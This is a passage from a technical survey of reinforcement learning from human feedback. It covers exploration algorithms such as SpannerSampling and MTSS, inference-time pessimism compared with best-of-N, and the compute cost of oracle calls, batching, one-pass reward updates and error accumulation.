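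Each pair that the learner keeps raises log det Σ by at least log(1 + ν²), so the collection must stay finite. With Foster and colleagues' threshold, it contains on the order of d²R²/β² pairs, ignoring logarithms. For 20 features, R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is 40,000. Drawing more responses per prompt makes the learner less likely to miss something important, but doesn't raise this limit on feedback.

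In each round of exploration, the learner then fits θ to all observed reward differences by least squares. It draws a response y′ from π_ref and defines a reward for every other response relative to y′. This reward is ⟨θ, ψ⟩ if √(ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ) is at most ν, and 0 otherwise.

The truncation keeps the computation needed for sampling manageable. The threshold ν is small enough that the fitted reward difference is within β of the truth whenever the learner uses it, so the error changes a response's weight by a factor of at most e. For most prompts, the resulting policy therefore gives each response at most a constant multiple of C times its reference probability. Without truncation, a wrong estimate could increase the weight of some responses by a factor of up to about e^(R/β), even when C is small.

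The learner uses rejection sampling to draw from the truncated policy. It first draws N responses from π_ref and averages exp(reward/β) over them to get Ẑ, an estimate of the normalizing constant. It then draws new responses and accepts each with probability exp(reward/β)/(ẐM). If M is large enough, the first accepted response has exactly the right distribution. The learner observes the rewards of this response and y′, adds them to its data, and starts the next round. After the last round, it returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

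Foster and colleagues set M = 8e²C and N = 4M log(4/δ). With C = 100 and a failure probability of δ = 0.001, M is about 5,900 and N is about 196,000. The learner therefore generates about 196,000 responses to estimate one normalizing constant, then about 5,900 more on average before it accepts a response. With C = 8,000, as in the policies Xu and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, N is almost 16 million.

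Much of this comes from loose constants. If a developer knew that the policy's largest ratio was 100, the sampler's theorem would allow M = 400, and N would fall to about 13,000. But even after training, the final policy draws each response by rejection sampling, so answering a user's question could still require thousands of drafts.

The full guarantee, with logarithms omitted, is

- feedback: R²d²/(β · min(ε, β)) rewards
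- sampling: CR²/β² times the square of the feedback count
- prompts: R⁴d²/(β³ε).

For d = 20, R = 1, β = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and C = 100, these counts are 80,000 rewards, 64 trillion draws and 8 million prompts. The number of rewards is half of XPO's d²/ε², and it grows like 1/ε when ε is below β, for the same reason as in the plug-in method. The number of draws is polynomial, but it is far more than a developer could generate.

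To learn from comparisons, the algorithm replaces least squares with a logistic loss like DPO's. The guarantee then gains a factor exponential in R. Each fit is still a convex problem, so sampling accounts for most of the computation.

### Exploring token by token

The coverage ratio for a whole response can be huge even when the two policies differ little at each token. If the best policy doubles the probability of every token it chooses, its ratio for a 500-token response is 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150. Foster and colleagues' second algorithm, MTSS, depends on the largest ratio for a single next token, which is 2 here.

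MTSS works backward from the last token to the first. At each position, it collects informative prefixes, much as SpannerSampling collects pairs, and fits a next-token policy. It must be able to resume generation from any earlier prefix, which is easy for text. The amount of feedback it needs is polynomial in d, the response length H, 1/ε and the size of the parameters. The number of sampling calls is polynomial in the amount of feedback and the token-level ratio.

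The algorithm also assumes that the best policy's next-token probabilities have a linear softmax form. In the example with tokens a and b, each token's score is β times the logarithm of its total weight, which is 0.54 for a and 0.50 for b. A linear function of the features must match these scores, up to a shift that is the same for every token. A linear reward for complete responses does not guarantee this. The assumption leaves out much of the difficulty, because features that satisfy it already summarize the value of the possible continuations.

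Foster and colleagues present MTSS as a proof of concept, with much worse polynomial factors than SpannerSampling. It also works when each step is a longer piece of text, such as one lemma in a proof, and its complexity doesn't depend on the number of possible pieces.

Both algorithms require policies that are linear in known features. Foster and colleagues call the extension to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question they leave open. They expect their methods to work for classes with small eluder dimension, but see no clear way to extend them to realistic classes such as transformers. For nonlinear policies, even minimizing the DPO loss might require a separate oracle.

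### Pessimism at sampling time

If the reward model is fixed, a developer can apply pessimism while generating responses, without training a new policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this approach for one prompt at a time. Their algorithm can draw responses from π_ref and look up each one's estimated reward r̂. It works with any reward model, including a neural network, and needs no features.

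The usual method is best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. Suppose 99.9% of responses have a true and estimated reward of 0.5. The other 0.1% are flawed, with a true reward of 0 and an estimated reward of 1. The method then returns a flawed response 63% of the time when N = 1,000 and almost always when N = 8,192.

Let e be the root-mean-square error of r̂ on responses from π_ref, which is about 0.03 in this example. Best-of-N is at most N times as likely as π_ref to return any given response, so the average error of r̂ on the responses it returns is at most e√N. A larger N makes a good response more likely to be in the sample, but it also raises this bound. Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems the loss grows in proportion to e√N, up to logarithmic factors.

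Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the χ² penalty from χPO. The policy that maximizes estimated reward minus β times the χ²-divergence is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, r̂(x, y) − λ)/β,

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the weight of the χ² penalty, not the KL penalty. The algorithm draws from this policy in three steps:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, r̂ − λ)/β averages 1 over the sample. Sorting the estimated rewards makes this fast.
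3. Draw new responses and accept each with probability max(0, r̂ − λ)/(R − λ). Return the first one accepted, or one last draw if N attempts fail.

In the example with β = 0.05, λ is about 0.45. The algorithm accepts 9% of ordinary responses and every flawed one, so it takes 11 draws on average to return a response. Because flawed responses are rarely drawn, they make up only 1.1% of its outputs, and this share stays about the same however large N is. With a KL penalty and the same β, 96% of outputs would be flawed.

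With the χ² penalty, rejection sampling also needs only on the order of R/β draws, up to logarithmic factors, whereas sampling from a KL-regularized policy can take e^(R/β).

For a target policy with coefficient C₁ (the average of π/π_ref over its own responses), the loss of InferenceTimePessimism is at most

constant · [e√C₁ + βC₁ + e²/β].

Setting β = e/√C₁ makes all three terms equal to e√C₁. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general, except by a constant factor. With e = 0.01, C₁ = 16 and R = 1, the loss is 0.04, ignoring constants, and achieving it takes about 4,200 draws. The best general guarantee for best-of-N is a loss of about 0.19, at N = 380. Best-of-N matches the e√C₁ rate only if the target policy's largest probability ratio is about as small as C₁ and the developer chooses N well.

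The developer must choose β without knowing e or C₁, but once β is fixed, a larger N can't push the loss above the bound. The developer can also estimate a reward model's average error on π_ref's responses by collecting more judgements, which is easier than checking that a training run found the best policy.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single response from the model. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

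| Reward model | GSM8K: pessimism / best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism / best-of-N | MATH: pessimism / best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo, 7B | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism beat best-of-N in eight of the 12 comparisons, but the only clear difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two benchmarks. The setup also favoured pessimism, because the researchers used its best β but ran best-of-N with a fixed N of 8,192. Accuracy on GSM8K rose with N and then fell, so a smaller N would have reduced some of the harm from the weak reward model.

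Huang and colleagues suggest that pessimism can improve little on best-of-N in these tasks. Each answer is either right or wrong, and a policy that chooses evenly among the right answers has a largest ratio equal to C₁. When the two are equal, best-of-N should already be close to optimal. They expect a larger gap when the evaluation also grades the reasoning behind an answer, such as the steps of a proof, but leave testing this to future work.

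## How many oracle calls would a language-model training run make?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, a budget of 100,000 comparisons, rewards between 0 and 1, and a target error of ε = 0.05. Most of the theorems assume that online learners collect one comparison per round, so T = 100,000 here.

A training call takes roughly as much compute as the RPO run described earlier, which took three hours on eight A100 processors for a seven-billion-parameter model. Fitting a reward model of the same size takes slightly less, because it needs no pass through the reference policy. Policy optimization with PPO takes more, because it has to generate responses. Xiong and colleagues point out that PPO also often keeps a reward model, a value network and a reference model in memory, each potentially as large as the policy.

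Singhal and colleagues report that, with a one-billion-parameter model, AERO and SEA each generated about 3.5 million more responses than online DPO and used 93 to 103 more GPU-hours. Each extra response therefore took about 0.1 GPU-seconds, including scoring by the ensemble. A seven-billion-parameter model would need roughly seven times as long.

The table applies these prices. An asterisk marks a formula without its constants or logarithms, so the true count could differ severalfold.

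| Reduction | Oracle | Number of calls | In this example | Time on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate confidence bounds, α = 0.01 | Reward fit | Up to 1 + ⌈log₂(2R(1 + e^R)²/α²)⌉ per reward difference | 300,000 | 100 years |
| Policy against worst reward | Biased likelihood and policy optimization | 2R² log K/ε² * | 2,200 | 9 months |
| Pessimistic loss (RPO, χPO) | Modified DPO fit | 1 | 1 | 3 hours |
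| Optimistic loss (XPO, VPO) | DPO fit with a bonus | T | 100,000 | 34 years |
| Posterior sampling with 20 separate models | Reward fit and policy optimization | 21T | 2.1 million | 720 years |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Offline reward fit | ⌈log₂ T⌉ or ⌈log₂ log₂ T⌉ | 17 or 5 | 51 or 15 hours |
| Wu and colleagues' plug-in method, offline | MLE and policy optimization | 2 | 2 | 6 hours |
| The same method, online | MLE and policy optimization | 2T | 200,000 | 68 years |
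| Pessimism at sampling time | Weak sampling | R/β per response * | 4.2 million | 4 days |
| SpannerSampling | Weak sampling | (CR²/β²) × (number of rewards)² * | 64 trillion | 180,000 years |

The two sampling rows reuse the settings of the previous section. The proofs for the inverse-gap schedules are for numerical scores.

The online rows show how many oracle calls it takes to process 100,000 comparisons, which may not be enough to reach an error of 0.05. XPO's bound, for example, is higher than that even with 20 linear features.

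Treating every call as equal computation also overstates how much computation online methods need, because their early fits use little data. The 17 fits on the doubling schedule process about 131,000 comparisons in total, not much more than a single full fit. The five-fit schedule processes about 157,000 because its last fit comes when nearly all the data are in, so fewer calls can require slightly more computation.

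Retraining after every comparison is still impractical, since XPO would need 17 years even if the average fit used half the data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes earlier attempts to build optimism into RLHF as generally requiring too much computation at the scale of language models.

### Fewer rounds with larger batches

The obvious way to make fewer oracle calls is to collect many comparisons before each retraining. Xiong and colleagues study this approach for rewards that are linear in d features. In each round, their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and calls a policy-improvement oracle to get the best policy for that reward. Two policies then generate responses. One stays close to this best policy, and the other differs from it as much as the uncertainty justifies.

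In this linear setting, the number of rounds need not grow as ε shrinks. Let v be the difference between the two policies' average features. If earlier batches covered the direction v well, the learner would gain little from even the most uncertain comparison, so its current policy is already good. Otherwise, the new batch at least doubles the determinant of Σ, the matrix that describes which directions the data cover. The determinant can double only about d times, up to a logarithmic factor.

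The accuracy depends on the batch size, which is of order d/ε² if we treat the reward range as a constant. With 20 features and ε = 0.05, training takes about 20 rounds of 8,000 comparisons, or 160,000 in total. With the 4,096 features in the last layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it would take about 4,096 rounds of 1.6 million comparisons.

Xie and colleagues say that XPO's guarantee also holds with fewer rounds and larger batches. But however large the batches are, the coverability argument leaves an error term of order C_cov · R/N after N rounds, because the learner may have to visit a response before it can learn anything about it. For 16 candidate responses, C_cov can be 16, so reducing this term to 0.05 takes about 320 rounds when R = 1.

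Published runs range from far below these numbers to far above them.

| Run | Parameters | Rounds | Prompts per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO, XPO, SE-POPO and DEPO | 7–8 billion | 3 | One large batch |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic retraining | 9 billion | 8 | 25,600 |
| Online DPO, COPO, SEA and AERO | 8 billion | 300 | 128 |
| Online DPO, COPO, SEA and AERO | 1–1.5 billion | 500 | 128 |
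| Asghari and colleagues, continuous updates | 9 billion | Up to 3,125 | 64 |

Three rounds are too few for either argument to give a useful bound. The runs with hundreds of rounds have enough, but each round makes only a small update, and the theorems assume a full fit.

A method can also take more training runs than rounds. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds but tried five exploration weights in the first, for a total of about seven training runs.

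### Updating the model instead of refitting it

Asghari and colleagues compared periodic retraining with continuous updates. After every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, their periodic method trains a new reward model and a new policy from their original starting points on all the data so far. Shorter periods improve performance but require more computation. With 200,000 comparisons, eight retrainings amount to 4.6 passes over the full dataset. Retraining after every batch would take about 1,560 passes.

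Their online method adjusts both current models after each batch instead of retraining them. This can cause a sudden, large drop in performance, as happened with earlier online algorithms after some number of batches. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped, but sacrificed some performance.

Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive constant to the signal used in the policy update. That signal is normally a response's predicted chance of winning minus one half, and the update raises the response's probability in proportion to it. They support the change with experiments but no theorem. The method generates 2,048 responses for every 64 comparisons, so sampling takes up a large part of its compute.

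*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem for continuous updates, but only for the reward model. The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, rewards linear in known, fixed features, and bounds on both the features and the parameter vector θ.

An ordinary refit in round t takes about log t gradient steps to reach an error of 1/t, which is small enough not to dominate the statistical error. Each step uses all t comparisons, so the round processes on the order of t log t comparisons, counting repeats. Starting from the previous solution (a warm start) can reduce the number of steps, but each step still uses the whole dataset.

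Li and colleagues replace the old comparisons with a summary. Near its minimum, the total loss on past data looks like a quadratic bowl, and a matrix can store the bowl's curvature. When a new comparison arrives, the learner computes

θ_new = θ_old − η H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on that comparison, H is the curvature matrix including the new comparison, and η is a step size. If θ_new falls outside the allowed set, the learner moves it to the nearest allowed point, with distance measured by H. It can then discard the comparison.

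The computation per round no longer depends on t. Over 100,000 rounds, the formulas give about 55 billion gradient evaluations for repeated refitting and 100,000 for the one-pass method. The curvature matrix also defines a confidence set, so the learner can still compute pessimistic values or look for uncertain pairs. When the learner must choose good responses while it learns, the regret bound is of order d√(κT), smaller than the earlier bound for refitting by a factor of √κ, which is about 12 at R = 5.

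The measured saving is much smaller. Li and colleagues used four A800 GPUs to train a reward model on features from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with 6,400 comparisons in batches of eight.

| Choice of comparisons | Refitting | One-pass updates |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 4,982 seconds, 69.8% accuracy | 1,489 seconds, 70.4% accuracy |
| Random | 4,876 seconds, 69.5% accuracy | 1,456 seconds, 69.0% accuracy |

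The one-pass method was about 3.3 times as fast in both cases. The accuracy differences were close to the reported error margins of 0.3 to 0.6 points. One likely reason for the modest speedup is that both methods have to run the language model to compute features.

The "constant cost" also depends on the number of features. With 4,096 features, the matrix has about 17 million entries, so the experiments used an approximate update that avoids storing the matrix.

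The main limitation is the assumption of fixed features. If training also updates the language model inside the reward model, its features change and the stored curvature still describes the old ones. Li and colleagues leave changing features to future work. Their method also doesn't reduce the computation needed for policy optimization.

### How errors in the calls add up

A method that repeats its calls needs errors that don't accumulate. The game between policy and reward shows how this works. Let e be the average amount by which the reward player's fits miss their minimum. In round t, let π̃ be the policy that an exact update would produce and π_{t+1} the one that training produces. Define the policy error as

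ξ_t = average of log[π̃(y|x)/π_{t+1}(y|x)] over responses y from the target policy.

The inequality from the game's regret bound still holds for the exact update, but training error then increases the KL divergence from the target by ξ_t. Adding up the T rounds and dividing by T gives

Regret ≤ β · KL(π_tar ‖ π_1)/T + R²/(8β) + β · (average of ξ_t).

Setting β = R²/(4ε) and T = R² · KL(π_tar ‖ π_1)/(2ε²) makes the first two terms add up to ε. The reward player's error enters separately, as before. The final policy's penalized worst case is therefore below the target's by at most

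ε + e + [R²/(4ε)] · (average of ξ_t).

Neither error grows with the number of rounds, but the policy error is multiplied by 5 at ε = 0.05 and by 25 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.05, its contribution stays at or below 0.01 only if the average ξ_t is at most 0.002. For a 500-token response, that allows an average error of four millionths in each token's log-probability. The developer can't measure ξ_t directly because it depends on responses from the unknown target policy.

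Optimistic losses are also sensitive to optimization error. A fit whose total loss is e above the minimum adds up to e/λ to that round's regret. With XPO's theoretical weight, R = V = 1, 16 responses and log M = 46, λ is about 36 in the last of 100,000 rounds, dropping constants. Keeping e/λ below 0.01 then requires an average loss per comparison within four millionths of the minimum. If training stops 0.001 above the minimum average loss, e/λ is 2.8, which exceeds the reward range.

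Regression-based exploration tolerates such errors better. With 16 responses and 100,000 comparisons, MinMaxDB's bound on average regret is 0.19 when the total squared error is 46. An extra error of 0.001 per comparison raises the bound to 0.34, which is still informative.

The effects of early stopping and warm starts therefore depend on the reduction. Asghari and colleagues' offline baseline saves every 160th version of the policy and keeps the one with the highest win rate on held-out prompts. This protects against over-optimization, but a high win rate doesn't show that e or ξ_t is small.

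A warm start can prevent exploration when the loss has several peaks, as in the earlier example where C lost both comparisons. Zhang and colleagues start all three rounds of DEPO from the same base model. This avoids carrying over the previous round's solution, but training may still miss the highest peak.

### The algorithm in the theorem and the algorithm in the experiment

Many papers prove a guarantee for one algorithm and test another. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes both in detail, so the difference is easy to see. Its learner starts with a fixed set of unlabelled trajectories from a control task, such as moving a robot arm. It chooses pairs for the feedback source to compare, then trains a policy without further interaction.

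| Step | Algorithm they analyse | Algorithm they run |
|---|---|---|
| Represent uncertainty | All return functions that fit the comparisons | Several reward models trained on resampled comparisons |
| Find plausible policies | The best policy for each of these functions, using pessimistic values | A value function for each reward model, trained with a standard offline algorithm |
| Choose a comparison | The two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain | The two recorded trajectories on which two value functions disagree most |

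The implemented version replaces every difficult search with ordinary training. With M reward models, each new comparison takes M reward fits and M value-function fits, because the algorithm updates both after every answer. Ten comparisons with five models would take 100 training calls.

For the final policy, the program also gives less weight to future rewards where the value functions disagree most. This is a rough form of pessimism that doesn't require searching for the worst plausible reward.

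OPRIDE learned useful policies on Meta-World with as few as ten comparisons and outperformed earlier methods with the same purpose. This supports asking about differences between reward functions that affect the choice of policy, since many do not. But the theorem's guarantee depends on a confidence set that contains the true return function, and a handful of trained models may not include it.

DEPO has a similar gap between its theorem and its training program. In the theorem, the exploration bonuses shrink as coverage improves. The program instead rescales them by the median uncertainty of past pairs, so a typical bonus stays the same size however much data the learner has. The rescaled bonuses still rank pairs by uncertainty, but their size no longer indicates when the learner has explored enough.
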